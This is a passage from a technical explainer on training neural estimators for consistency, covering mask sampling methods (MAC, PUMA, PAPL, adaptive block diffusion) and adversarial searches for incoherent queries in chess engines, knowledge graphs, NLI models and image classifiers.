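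They arrange the masks in a lattice. Each of the 2^N masks is a point, and a line connects any two masks that differ by one variable. The line between {1} and {1, 3}, for example, represents the probability of variable 3 given variable 1. To find the probability of some observed values, the model starts at their mask and removes one variable at a time until none are left, multiplying the conditionals along the way. An ordinary any-order model removes variables in a random order. MAC always removes the highest-numbered one, so {1, 3, 4} leads to {1, 3}, then to {1}, then to the empty mask, and the probability is

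P(1) · P(3|1) · P(4|1, 3)

Under this rule, each mask except the empty one adds just one conditional to the list. With 20 variables, the network has to learn 1,048,575 conditionals instead of 10,485,760.

Some conditionals lie on many routes. With three variables and all eight masks equally likely, the routes use them as follows:

| Conditional | Masks whose route includes it | Share of all uses |
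|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 2, 3} | 4/12 |
| 2 | {2}, {2, 3} | 2/12 |
| 2 given 1 | {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} | 2/12 |
| 3 | {3} | 1/12 |
| 3 given 1 | {1, 3} | 1/12 |
| 3 given 2 | {2, 3} | 1/12 |
| 3 given 1 and 2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/12 |

MAC trains on conditionals in roughly these proportions. In general, it draws a mask from the deployment distribution and trains on the conditionals along that mask's route. Designers can use any deployment distribution without changing the rest of the procedure.

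These shares favor masks with few observed variables, because most routes pass through them. In a simulation with 12 variables and a million draws, the mask containing only variable 1 came up 76,381 times, compared with 7,037 in the deployment distribution. There are only 12 one-variable masks, and Shih and colleagues suspected that repeating them so often would make the network generalize worse to unseen masks. They therefore multiplied each mask's probability by one plus its number of observed variables. This reduced the count for variable 1 alone to 41,441 and raised the count for the mask containing everything except variable 12 from 6,935 to 21,094.

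### Gains and losses

Shih and colleagues compared MAC with an ordinary any-order model that had the same architecture and was trained for the same number of passes through the data. Their deployment distribution made every mask size equally likely. The losses below are in bits per character for text and bits per color value for images, and lower is better.

| Data | Whole examples, MAC | Whole examples, any-order | Random subsets, MAC | Random subsets, any-order |
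|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text8 | 1.40 | 1.48 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.81 | 2.86 | 1.81 | 1.84 |
| ImageNet32 | 3.58 | 3.60 | 2.08 | 2.10 |

On Text8, MAC also beat a published any-order result of 1.43 that took more than four times as many training passes. It came close to the 1.35 of a model that predicts text in only one order. MAC also predicts a whole passage in a single fixed order, which probably explains part of the gain. On CIFAR-10, a published any-order model reached 2.69 with 2.5 times as many passes, so the comparison doesn't show whether MAC's advantage would persist with longer training.

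Shih and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately on Text8. Using one route per mask without the weighting helped slightly, as did weighting the conditionals while keeping random routes. Combining the two helped more, and adjusting for mask size helped further.

On five tables of continuous data, MAC matched or beat the original model on every test of marginal probabilities. For conditional probabilities, it did better on three datasets and worse on two. On the two where it did worse, the average log-likelihood fell from 0.31 to 0.07 for miniboone, a table of particle-physics measurements, and from 86.70 to 86.05 for bsds, which contains image patches. Each experiment used a single training run, so small differences in either direction could be chance.

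### Contradictions that remain

Using one route per mask removes the duplicate definitions, but it doesn't enforce the sum rule. Take three yes-or-no variables A, B and C, numbered in that order, and suppose that a MAC model gives these answers:

- P(A) = 0.5
- P(B|A) = 0.9
- P(C|A, B) = 0.8
- P(C|A, not B) = 0.3
- P(C|A) = 0.7

The route for "A and C" gives 0.5 · 0.7 = 0.35. By the sum rule over B, it should be

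0.5 · 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.1 · 0.3 = 0.36 + 0.015 = 0.375

Each mask has only one route, so there is only one value for "A, B and C". But the network outputs P(C|A) separately, and nothing forces it to match the 0.75 that the other answers imply.

The contradiction can produce an impossible probability. Dividing the probability of "A, B and C" (0.36) by that of "A and C" (0.35) gives P(B|A, C) of about 1.03. Shih and colleagues warn of this problem and suggest predicting the hidden variables one at a time instead, which always gives valid probabilities but may bias them more.

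The more surplus numbers a model outputs, the more room it has for contradiction. Three yes-or-no variables need seven numbers to determine their joint distribution. An ordinary any-order model outputs 27 and MAC outputs 13, so MAC removes 14 of the 20 surplus numbers. Sums over C, the highest-numbered variable, are always consistent because the probabilities of C and not C add up to 1. A consistency loss for a MAC model would therefore only need to check sums over the other variables.

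### Following the order of generation

Masked diffusion models, such as LLaDA and Dream-7B, generate text by starting with every token hidden and filling in a few at a time. They usually start with the positions where the network's most probable token has the highest probability. Generation therefore produces only a small fraction of the possible masks, while standard training draws masks at random.

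Kim, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Training for the Worst*, propose a method called PUMA (Progressive UnMAsking) that trains on the masks generation would produce:

1. Take a real text and hide every token except those in the prompt.
2. Let the network predict all the hidden tokens, and train it on the result.
3. Reveal the *true* tokens at the positions where the network was most confident.
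4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the text is complete, then start a new one.

The predictions in step 2 also supply the confidence scores for step 3, so PUMA needs no extra network evaluations. To keep the sequence of masks from becoming too long, PUMA also reveals any token whose predicted probability exceeds 0.9, and it reveals many tokens per step early in training, when the network's confidence is still unreliable.

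The final network's preferred order isn't known during training, so PUMA uses the current network's order. This worked well on Sudoku puzzles, where the order in which training revealed the cells quickly approached the final network's order, until the average cell was about half a step out of place.

### Masks chosen by looking at the data

A sampler that selects queries based on the data can change what a network learns from a likelihood loss. In the earlier record of 100 days, 27 had rain and wet ground, and 14 had wet ground without rain. If training shows the network wet ground and hides whether it rained, the network should learn that P(R|W) is 27/41, or about 0.66. But if the sampler skips half of the wet days without rain, the network sees 27 days with rain and 7 without, and learns 0.79. Skipping half of each group would do no harm, because the proportions would stay the same.

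Kim and colleagues prove the general rule. Let x be a complete text and z a version of it with some tokens hidden. By Bayes' rule,

P(x|z) ∝ P(x) · P(sampler produces z from x)

If the sampler's choices depend only on visible tokens, the last factor is the same for every complete text that fits z. It then cancels, and the best prediction is still the true conditional probability. PUMA satisfies this condition because the network's confidence depends only on visible tokens.

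A consistency loss doesn't need this condition. Its residual compares the network's answers for particular values, and the true distribution makes that residual zero for every value. Checking the two routes to "rain and wet" more often on some days than on others doesn't change which answers agree. The sampler can therefore use every value, including those hidden from the network, or choose constraints because their residuals are large. The choice still affects the result if the network can't satisfy all the constraints at once. When training combines both losses, the likelihood loss must still meet the condition, and giving each loss its own sampler is a simple way to ensure this.

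### How much faster PUMA trains

Kim and colleagues trained a network with 125 million parameters on 11.8 million math problems whose solutions were short Python programs. They tested it on GSM8K, a standard set of school-level word problems. Random masking took up to 2.3 times as many training steps as PUMA to reach the same accuracy. Each PUMA step took about 10% longer in their implementation, so random masking took closer to 2.1 times as long overall. When both methods started from a network that could already predict text from left to right, PUMA needed about a quarter as many steps as random masking.

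The researchers also fine-tuned Dream-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 700,000 programming examples. PUMA raised the model's score on the HumanEval programming test by about 10 percentage points, compared with at most 3 for random masking. On another test, MBPP, PUMA raised the score by about 5 points, while the results for random masking fluctuated.

PUMA trains for one way of choosing the next tokens, but its advantage extended to others. These are the GSM8K accuracies of the 125-million-parameter model:

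| Tokens filled in at each step | PUMA | Random masks |
|---|---|---|
| The 2 most confident | 39.1% | 33.6% |
| The 10 most confident | 28.0% | 22.4% |
| The 20 most confident | 14.1% | 8.6% |
| All with confidence above 0.8 | 36.3% | 31.0% |
| The 2 most confident, after sampling their values at random | 39.5% | 33.4% |

All these procedures rely on confidence, so they probably visit similar masks. The network's likelihood loss under random masks is a better indication of how well it answers arbitrary queries. PUMA's loss was slightly higher on the math problems, at about 0.06 compared with 0.05, but lower on the programming data.

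Kim and colleagues also construct a problem in which random masking needs exponentially more data than an ideal reveal order. One variable depends on d others, and seeing only some of them gives no useful information about it. If each variable is hidden with probability 1/2 and d is 20, the one useful mask, which hides only the dependent variable, comes up about once in two million draws. The ideal order produces it once every 21 steps. However, the exponential gap depends on a fixed hiding probability. Standard training draws that probability at random, which raises the chance of the useful mask to 1/[(d + 1)(d + 2)], or one in 462. The ideal order still produces it 22 times as often.

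### Changing the weights instead of the masks

*Planner Aware Path Learning in Diffusion Language Models Training* (Peng, Bezemek and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler method called PAPL. It keeps random masks but multiplies each hidden token's loss by 1 + α · w. The weight w is larger when the network gives the true token a high probability, and α controls how strong this effect is. The weighting is meant to concentrate training on the predictions that generation would make next.

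PAPL increased the share of generated proteins with a plausible folded structure from 42.4% to 59.4%. On HumanEval, the chance that at least one of ten attempts was correct rose from 31.1% to 38.4%. Single-attempt accuracy rose slightly on HumanEval and fell slightly on MBPP.

Kim and colleagues could not reproduce such gains on Sudoku or the math problems. PAPL didn't speed up training on either and often made the results worse, with or without PUMA. They conclude that changing the masks can work much better than changing the weights when results depend on the order of generation.

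Part of the problem may be that PAPL's weights depend on the hidden token. In a simplified case, two possible tokens have true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and each token's loss is weighted by 1 plus the network's current probability for that token. The more probable token then gets more weight, and training settles on a probability of about 0.77 for it instead of 0.7. Peng and colleagues derive a full training objective that corrects for the use of hidden tokens, but PAPL omits the correction to keep training simple.

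Weighting a consistency loss would not cause this bias, because multiplying a squared residual by a positive number doesn't change where it is zero. PAPL's poor results on puzzles and math are therefore only weak evidence against weighting residuals. But weighting cannot train a network on masks that the sampler never draws.

### When the network's own order misleads

Both methods use the network's current confidence to help choose what it is trained on. In *The Confidence Shortcut*, Kim and No (2026) tested whether this could reinforce the network's mistakes. They compared random masks, PUMA and PAPL using the same data, architecture and number of training steps.

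The main test was adding two 32-digit numbers. If the two digits in a column add up to 9, the column passes on whatever carry it receives. A long run of such columns makes the sum's digit just to the left of the run depend on a carry from far to the right. Long runs are rare in random sums, because the chance that w given columns all add up to 9 is 1 in 10^w. A network that uses only a few columns will therefore usually be right and confident.

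The table shows accuracy when each network filled in its most confident answers first. PAPL used α = 1 for addition and α = 5 for the other tasks.

| Task | Random masks | PUMA | PAPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary additions | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Additions with a run of at least 28 columns | 99.2% | 90.8% | 2.6% |
| Mazes with a corridor of at least 60 cells | 93.0% | 67.5% | 56.0% |
| Arithmetic expressions nested five deep | 99.6% | 83.0% | 46.6% |
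| Reaching a target number with four given numbers | 53.0% | 31.7% | 51.8% |
| Sudoku, share of blank cells | 62.9% | 75.3% | 63.0% |

The ordinary additions show almost no difference, so a test that followed typical use would have missed the damage. On the long runs, PUMA filled in the digit above the run before any digit within it in 32.9% of cases, compared with 0.2% for random masks. All 751 of these early predictions were based on a guess from the digit's own column, which was right 441 times and wrong 310 times.

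Filling in the digits from right to left, as people do by hand, brought PUMA's accuracy on long runs back to 100%, so the network had learned the right conditionals but had been using them in the wrong order. PAPL reached only 3.0% on the longest runs even when filling in digits from right to left, so it had failed to learn some of the conditionals.

Kim and No recommend keeping random masks as the basis of training and improving the order of generation separately. Sudoku is the exception in their results. They suggest that confident predictions there provide reliable constraints on the remaining cells.

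The addition example shows why a sampler for consistency training should include orders that generation doesn't use. When filling in the same sum from right to left and in order of confidence gives different answers, the two orders give different joint probabilities for at least some digits. A consistency check could detect this only by comparing the two orders, so it would miss the difference if the sampler always followed the network's confidence.

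### When use departs from the forecast

In *Adaptive Block Diffusion*, Jain (2026) measured how language models perform when used in a way they were not trained for. The models fill in text in blocks from left to right, predicting the tokens within each block in parallel. With a block size of 1, they predict one token at a time. Larger blocks are faster but harder to predict well.

Most of the models use a single block size in training. Jain's own method, Adaptive Block Diffusion, trains on sizes 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128. It chooses size 1 about half the time, and each doubling in size halves the probability. The table gives *perplexity*, a standard measure of prediction error, so lower is better. A model choosing evenly among 30 tokens would have a perplexity of 30.

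| Block size in training | Used at size 1 | Used at size 4 | Used at size 16 | Used at size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 only | 106.6 | 52.5 | 37.2 | 31.9 |
| 4 (after initial training at 128) | 28.1 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 38.6 |
| 16 (after initial training at 128) | 33.1 | 30.3 | 30.6 | 32.3 |
| Mixed sizes (after initial training at 128) | 24.8 | 27.5 | 31.0 | 33.7 |

The model trained only on full-length blocks did more than three times worse at size 1 than at size 128, even though small blocks should be easier because the model has more of the preceding text before each prediction. Training on a mixture of block sizes fixed this but made the result at size 128 modestly worse, raising it from 31.9 to 33.7. The mixture-trained model beat the model specialized for size 4 at that size and was slightly worse than the other specialists at theirs.

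Jain also proves that a model with the lowest possible average error over the training settings is optimal at every setting that training covers, and so in any use that stays within those settings. The proof assumes that one model can be optimal at every setting at once. This assumption can fail when capacity is limited, as in the earlier example with residuals t and t − 1.

Jain's own experiments suggest that the assumption fails here too. Three ways of weighting the same eight block sizes gave different results:

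| Weighting of block sizes in training | Used at size 1 | Used at size 16 | Used at size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly small blocks | 24.8 | 31.0 | 33.7 |
| Mostly medium blocks | 28.0 | 30.3 | 33.0 |
| All sizes equally | 30.9 | 31.5 | 32.6 |

All three weightings have the same support, so the theorem implies that a model with the lowest average error under any of them would do equally well at every size. Incomplete training could also cause differences. Either way, designers have to choose how much accuracy to give up at one block size to improve it at another.

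Another of Jain's experiments shows how sharply performance can fall outside the training range. A model trained from scratch on random block lengths, without the initial phase at full length, had a perplexity of 31.8 at size 32, 44.1 at size 64 and 142.7 at size 128. Jain attributes the increase to the missing initial phase. However, with the default settings in the published code, this training distribution never draws a block longer than 32 tokens, so the model may not have trained on sizes 64 and 128. A model that trained on full-length blocks before training on the same distribution had a perplexity of 32.4 at size 128.

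### Estimating the deployment distribution

If a system is already in use, its logs are the obvious starting point for choosing weights. Counting exact masks isn't enough, because with many variables most possible masks never appear in a log. By the standard Good–Turing estimate, the share of future queries with a mask not yet in the log is roughly the number of masks that occur exactly once, divided by the number of logged queries. If 1,500 masks occur only once in a log of 10,000 queries, about 15% of future queries will have new masks.

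A sampler can cover some queries missing from the log by making small changes to logged masks, such as adding or removing a variable. It can also match broader features of the log, such as how many variables users provide and which ones tend to appear together. Both methods rely on new queries resembling old ones.

Logs also record which values occur with which masks. MAC's experiments drew masks independently of values, but in practice the two are often related. A doctor may order a second blood test only because the first was abnormal, so queries that include both results will contain unusual values. A consistency loss can use logged queries as they are, because it doesn't need the true values of the hidden variables. A likelihood loss needs those values, so designers would have to apply the logged masks to complete records instead.

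The questions users ask may differ from the queries the network receives. In MAC, finding the probability of three observed values takes three conditionals, but a log of user questions would contain only one entry for that question. Designers should therefore record the network's inputs, or calculate them by following the inference procedure for each logged question. The difference is smaller for a network that outputs marginals directly.

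Before a system has users, designers can simulate its use. PUMA does this in part, but it always reveals true tokens, so the network never trains on its own mistakes. *MDPO* (He, Renz and colleagues, 2025) has the model generate complete answers by its usual procedure and trains it on the partly hidden texts produced along the way. The starting model, LLaDA, solved 18.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition math questions. On another 9.8%, it produced a correct answer at an intermediate step and then replaced it with a wrong one. Training only on correct partial texts may leave a model poorly prepared for such situations.

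With the same number of weight updates, their method improved on the previous best by 9.6% on MATH-500 and by 54.2% on the task of reaching a target number. These gains don't isolate the effect of more realistic queries, because the method also rewards correct answers instead of fitting recorded text. Simulated use is easier to set up for a consistency loss, which requires neither recorded answers nor a way to grade them.

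Even a perfect forecast of user queries doesn't determine how often to sample each constraint, because some necessary constraints involve queries that users never ask. Suppose users ask only about the pair A and B and the pair B and C. The two sets of answers must imply the same probability for B. With one-variable constraints, the sampler has to include B alone as a connecting query, even though no user asks about it. Otherwise, the two sets of answers could contradict each other without affecting the loss.

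One way to include such connections is to draw a query from the forecast and choose a variable at random. The constraint links the query to the same query with that variable removed, or with it added if it was absent. In the example, removing A from the first pair and C from the second leaves B in both cases, so both queries are checked against B. Queries that differ by more variables need either a chain of such constraints, some of which involve no user query, or longer constraints that link them directly.

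Designers can test a forecast of future queries by fitting the query distribution to older logs and measuring the average residual on the newest ones. If the average residual is much larger than the training loss, use has probably shifted or the sampler is missing common queries. This test can't detect queries that users have learned to avoid because the current system answers them badly, and these may become common once the system improves.

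Mixing the forecast with a broad distribution protects against some of these errors, as the density-ratio bound shows. The broad distribution gives unexpected queries a nonzero chance of being sampled, though each may be sampled very rarely. Designers need this protection most when they can't rely on past queries to predict future ones, for example when an agent under review chooses the queries.

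## Searching for the most incoherent queries

An agent that chooses its own queries might pick exactly the ones on which an estimator's answers are inconsistent, however rare they are. An incoherence search uses the network's own residuals to look for those queries during training, so it doesn't require predicting which queries will be used.

### The min-max problem

Training on the results of a search replaces the average in the consistency loss with a maximum:

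minimize over θ: L(θ) + λ · max_c r_θ(c)²

where θ stands for the network's parameters, L is the likelihood loss, and λ is the weight on consistency. An inner step holds θ fixed and looks for the constraint c with the largest residual. An outer step then changes θ to reduce the loss on that constraint, and the two steps alternate.

In the earlier example with residuals t and 3(t − 1), the worst error is smallest at t = 0.75. Above that value, the inner step returns the first constraint and the outer step lowers t. Below it, the inner step returns the second constraint and the outer step raises t. If the steps are small enough, training settles near 0.75 without anyone having to work out the right weights in advance.

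With millions of constraints, the inner step can only approximate the maximum. It also skips constraints with moderate residuals, whereas sampling in proportion to error would still draw some of them.

### Finding violations that random draws miss

Suppose one mask over 20 variables has a residual of 1, and the residual of any other mask halves for each variable on which it differs from that one. A random mask differs on about ten variables, so a search that starts there, tries all 20 single-variable changes each round and keeps the best one needs about ten rounds, or 200 evaluations, to find the mask with the highest residual. Random drawing needs about a million evaluations on average. But if every other mask had a residual of zero, the changes would usually all look equally good, and the search would do no better than random drawing.

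*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) compared the two approaches on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. Leela scores each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a position has no pawns and neither player can castle, rotating the board shouldn't change the score.

They searched with a *genetic algorithm*, which needs only the program's scores, not gradients. It started with 1,000 random boards and scored each by how much the program's evaluation changed when the board was rotated by 180 degrees. It then selected boards with large changes, swapped pieces between pairs of them, and altered each one slightly, for example by moving a piece. It repeated these steps for up to 20 rounds, then started again with new boards, until it had examined 50,000 positions, the same number as the random search. The table shows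 the share of positions with a difference above each threshold, in the strongest setting they used for this comparison.

| Difference in evaluation | Random search | Genetic search, range over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5–8.9% |
| Above 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7–3.8% |
| Above 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9–1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Above 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08–0.2% |

The genetic search found fewer small failures but many more large ones. Fluri and colleagues report an advantage of up to nine times, which matches the first run, where the rates of differences above 0.75 were 0.09% and 0.01%. That ratio is imprecise because 0.01% of 50,000 positions is only about five, and in the second run the advantage was closer to twenty times. The percentages don't estimate how often the program fails, because a genetic search keeps editing its most successful boards, so many of its failures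 may be near copies of each other.

A search can be much simpler if it uses the model's internals. Fluri and colleagues also tested a language model that reads the facts of a legal case and predicts whether a human rights violation occurred. When they paraphrased a randomly chosen fact, the prediction changed only if the model's original probability was close to 50%. They then paraphrased the fact the model attended to most, which took no optimization to find. This flipped half of the "no violation" predictions and 7% of the "violation" predictions.

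These experiments show that a search can find severe contradictions in existing models more efficiently than random sampling can. They did not train the models, so they do not show that training on those contradictions removes them.

### Logical rules and artificial entities

In *Adversarial Sets for Regularising Neural Link Predictors*, Minervini, Demeester and colleagues (2017) went further by training on what the search found. Their networks predict missing facts in a *knowledge graph*, a database of facts such as "a cat is a feline". Each network represents every entity (cat, feline, animal) by a vector, its *embedding*, and scores each possible fact separately. It can therefore accept that a cat is a feline and that a feline is an animal, but reject that a cat is an animal.

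The constraints are logical rules of the form "if the body is true, the head is true". The penalty for breaking a rule is

max(0, score of body − score of head)

If the body has several parts, its score is the lowest score among them. For example, if "a cat is a feline" scores 4, "a feline is an animal" scores 3 and "a cat is an animal" scores 1, the penalty is 3 − 1 = 2.

WN18, a dataset of relations between English word senses, has 40,943 entities, so a rule about three entities has about 69 trillion instances. Earlier methods applied rules to randomly chosen real entities, many of which may already satisfy them. Minervini and colleagues search over embeddings instead:

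1. Start with the embeddings of randomly chosen entities.
2. Use gradient ascent to change these vectors so that the penalty grows, while keeping them within the region that real embeddings occupy.
3. Hold the resulting vectors fixed and train the network on the known facts and on the penalty for these vectors.
4. Repeat with the updated network.

The vectors the search returns usually don't belong to any real entity. This helps because the network can't reduce the penalty by adjusting what it stores about a particular cat, so it has to change how the relations work.

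To test whether this teaches the network a rule, the researchers built small artificial graphs with 30 entities, 15 relations and 135 training facts. The training facts contained no evidence for the rules. The researchers then tested the network on facts that followed from the rules. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, where 100 means that every true fact scores above every false one. The figures below are for networks whose embeddings have coordinates between 0 and 1. DistMult and ComplEx are two ways of computing scores.

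| Rule | DistMult, no rules | DistMult, with search | ComplEx, no rules | ComplEx, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One relation implies another | 59.2 | 86.3 | 60.8 | 85.8 |
| A relation is transitive | 45.0 | 65.9 | 40.9 | 54.8 |
| Two relations in sequence imply a third | 41.9 | 44.9 | 39.1 | 40.3 |

The gains shrink as the rules involve more entities and relations. These networks take one search step for every ten training steps, so a longer search might have done better on the harder rules.

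The second test used FB122, a collection of 112,476 facts about people, places and sports, with a published set of rules. The score is *mean reciprocal rank*, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so a perfect score is 1.

| Test facts | DistMult | DistMult, with search | ComplEx | ComplEx, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow from the rules | 0.874 | 0.948 | 0.887 | 0.984 |
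| Don't follow from the rules | 0.313 | 0.330 | 0.329 | 0.338 |
| All | 0.628 | 0.675 | 0.641 | 0.698 |

Nearly all the improvement is in facts that the rules imply. Since the search trained the network on artificial vectors, this improvement shows that the benefit extended to real entities. But the search made no significant improvement on the full WN18 dataset. Minervini and colleagues suggest that the network already had enough data to learn the rules. When they kept only 20% of the training facts for the relations that the rules predict, the search raised ComplEx's score from 0.356 to 0.366.

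Whether the search was better than random sampling is less clear. The comparison is with KALE, an earlier method that applies rules to real entities. KALE raised its own base model's score on FB122 from 0.480 to 0.523, or 9.0%, while the search raised ComplEx's score by 8.9%. These figures don't settle the question because the base models differ and ComplEx had less room to improve.

The rules are also one-sided and come from outside the network, whereas a consistency loss uses equations that hold for every joint distribution. The procedure applies most directly to estimators with continuous inputs, because the search can follow gradients through the observed values. Masks are discrete, so searching over them requires making edits, as in chess.

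### Worst cases with exact answers

For some simple rules, Minervini and colleagues replace the inner search with a formula. DistMult describes a relation by a list of numbers θ_i, and scores a fact about two entities with embeddings g and h as Σ θ_i · g_i · h_i. Take the rule that a country contains its capital, with b for the relation "has as capital" and r for "contains". The body's score minus the head's is

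Σ (b_i − r_i) · g_i · h_i

If all coordinates of the embeddings lie between 0 and 1, so does each product g_i · h_i. The worst case sets this product to 1 where b_i exceeds r_i and to 0 elsewhere, so the largest penalty is

Σ max(0, b_i − r_i)

With b = (0.8, 0.2) and r = (0.5, 0.6), the worst violation is 0.3. Raising the first number in r from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces it to zero, and the rule then holds for every pair of embeddings in the allowed region, including those of entities added later. This formula gives the exact worst violation, while ordinary searches give only a lower bound.

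Searching over too large a region of embeddings can make the network satisfy a stronger condition than intended. If embeddings instead have length 1 and can include negative numbers, the worst case is the largest absolute difference between b_i and r_i, which is 0.4 in the example. Training then pushes the two relations to become identical, so the network would also learn that every place in a country is its capital.

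Training with the formulas took about a fifth as long as training with the search. On FB122, ComplEx reached 0.680 with the formulas and 0.698 with the search. The formulas cover only simple rules and simple scoring functions, and a deep network that answers conditional queries has no comparable shortcut.

The maximum can also be computed exactly when the list of queries is fixed. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5, an opponent can sell the forecaster a bet on each, with a payout of 1. The opponent collects 1.10, pays out 1 and keeps 0.10 in either case. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses linear programs to compute the largest such profit against a language model's forecasts of events in stock returns data. It reports substantial incoherence, which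 grew when the events had richer logical relationships.

The linear program searches over bets, not questions, so it finds the worst contradiction within one set of answers but doesn't identify which questions to ask next. The choice of questions matters a lot, because irrelevant details in the context could increase incoherence by a factor of ten. Andrews and Sarkar used this measure of incoherence for evaluation, but a training procedure could combine it with an outer search over questions.

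### Keeping the search to plausible queries

An unrestricted search may return queries that nobody would ask, especially when it maximizes log residuals. If one route gives a combination of values a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the other gives it 10⁻¹², the residual is about 6.9, far larger than any in the rain example. Training would then focus on a combination that almost never occurs. Searching only constraints where at least one side exceeds 0.001 would exclude this combination.

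Text needs a different kind of limit, since most strings of words are nonsense. *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge* (Minervini and Riedel, 2018) studies *natural language inference*, where a network decides whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or does neither. One of the paper's five rules is that contradiction is symmetric, so if sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A.

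After standard training on SNLI, a large natural language inference dataset, three networks often violated this rule even on their own training data. When they predicted that one sentence contradicted another, they failed to predict the reverse contradiction 9.8% (ESIM), 16.7% (DAM) and 46.2% (cBiLSTM) of the time.

The search starts from real sentences or sentences that a language model generates. It then changes a word, deletes a phrase, or inserts a phrase from another sentence, and looks for edits that increase the violation. It rejects sentences to which the language model assigns too low a probability. In one case, changing "pushing" to "carrying" in the second sentence of a pair raised the violation from 0.01 to 0.92.

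The language model checks fluency but can't guarantee that a sentence makes sense. In one published example, a dog hosts an event. A stricter limit would give more sensible sentences but leave fewer of them to search.

Minervini and Riedel trained the three networks further on the violations the search found. To test the retrained networks, they took sentence pairs from the SNLI test set, which training had not used, and selected the 100 on which an original network was most inconsistent. They included each pair in both orders and labelled the reversed pairs by hand. The table shows accuracy before and after the additional training.

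| Pairs selected using | DAM | ESIM | cBiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 47.4% → 83.3% | 72.4% → 89.1% | 56.3% → 85.4% |
| ESIM | 55.7% → 71.4% | 52.1% → 78.1% | 47.9% → 74.0% |
| cBiLSTM | 81.5% → 93.0% | 87.0% → 96.5% | 51.5% → 92.5% |

The entries for networks tested on pairs selected using their own original versions exaggerate the benefit, because any change to a network would probably help on its own worst cases. The other entries are more informative. DAM gained about 16 percentage points on pairs selected using ESIM, compared with 36 points on pairs selected using its own original version. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI test pairs barely changed, with DAM's rising from 86.3% to 86.4%. All these comparisons are with networks trained without the penalty, so they don't show how much the search added over applying the same rules to random pairs.

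Language models can also generate the queries. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one model acts as both a Challenger, which writes tasks, and a Solver, which answers them. The Challenger earns more reward when the Solver does badly. A penalty for moving too far from the original model keeps the Challenger from producing meaningless text. The same setup could reward a query generator when its queries have large residuals, instead of when the Solver answers poorly.

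A more serious problem is that the search can return a query for which the constraint is false. The sum and product rules hold for all values, so an implausible combination can waste training but can't teach a false equation. Paraphrases are less safe because an edit can change the meaning, in which case the two answers should differ. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports about 560,000 automated consistency tests on three language models. Researchers checked 937 of the apparent violations by hand and found that only about 62% were real.

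A search for large residuals could raise the share of false violations. Suppose 1% of the candidate paraphrases change the meaning and almost always produce a large residual, while only 0.1% of the valid paraphrases produce one. About 91% of the large residuals are then false violations. As training removes the real violations, this share rises further, and the network increasingly learns to give the same answer to different questions.

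### Random and worst-case directions

*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) provides a more controlled comparison between random draws and a search. The method trains image classifiers with few labels, and it penalizes a network for giving different predictions for an image x and a slightly altered image x + r. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions and needs no label, so it is a kind of consistency loss. The alteration r has a fixed length ε, and the comparison is between choosing its direction at random and choosing the direction that changes the prediction most.

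Finding the worst direction takes an extra step because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when r = 0. Its gradient there is also zero and points nowhere. For small r, the divergence is approximately ½ · rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The worst direction is the leading eigenvector of H, the direction that H stretches the most. *Power iteration* finds it by multiplying a random vector by H repeatedly, and the method needs only one gradient for each multiplication:

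1. Draw a random direction d.
2. Move the image a tiny distance along d and compute the gradient of the divergence with respect to the alteration. This gradient is proportional to H · d.
3. Rescale the gradient to length ε and use it as r.
4. Train the network to reduce the divergence between its predictions for x and x + r, treating r as fixed.

If H has eigenvalues of 10 and 1 and the random direction lies halfway between their eigenvectors, multiplying it by H once turns it to within 6 degrees of the worst direction. The worst direction's advantage over random ones can be much larger for images. If a prediction for a 784-pixel image is sensitive in only one direction, a random alteration produces on average 1/784 of the worst divergence.

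Each training step needs K + 2 backward passes through the network, where K is the number of multiplications. Random directions therefore need two passes, and one multiplication raises the number to three. Miyato and colleagues tested both methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The table gives the test error rates.

| Data | Labelled images | Random direction | Worst-case direction |
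|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| MNIST | 100 | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 18.56% | 14.87% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.41% | 6.83% |

The worst-case direction did better than random directions every time, and by the largest factor when labels were scarcest. Part of the reason could be that random directions give noisier gradients. To test this, the researchers averaged the gradients from nine random directions at each step on MNIST, which made the noise about equal early in training. They also tuned the penalty's weight for the random version. The random version still did worse, so lower noise alone doesn't explain the worst-case direction's advantage.

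A rough search was enough, since using four multiplications instead of one did not lower a larger network's error rate on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels (14.25% with four, 14.18% with one). Miyato and colleagues warn that other datasets and networks might need more multiplications. They also found that a large ε hurt accuracy, because the network then had to give constant predictions over images that no longer looked natural.

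The results measure classification accuracy, not residuals, so they are only indirect evidence for consistency training. The penalty also assumes that nearby images have the same label, which gives it information about the right answers that the rules of probability don't provide. The comparison of sampling methods may still carry over. One extra pass to find a sensitive direction worked better than nine random draws.

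Virtual adversarial training was among the best methods of its time for learning from few labels. It searches over small additions to each image. *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) widened the search by using transformations of the image instead. More recent methods apply the same idea inside language models.

### Queries the search never visited

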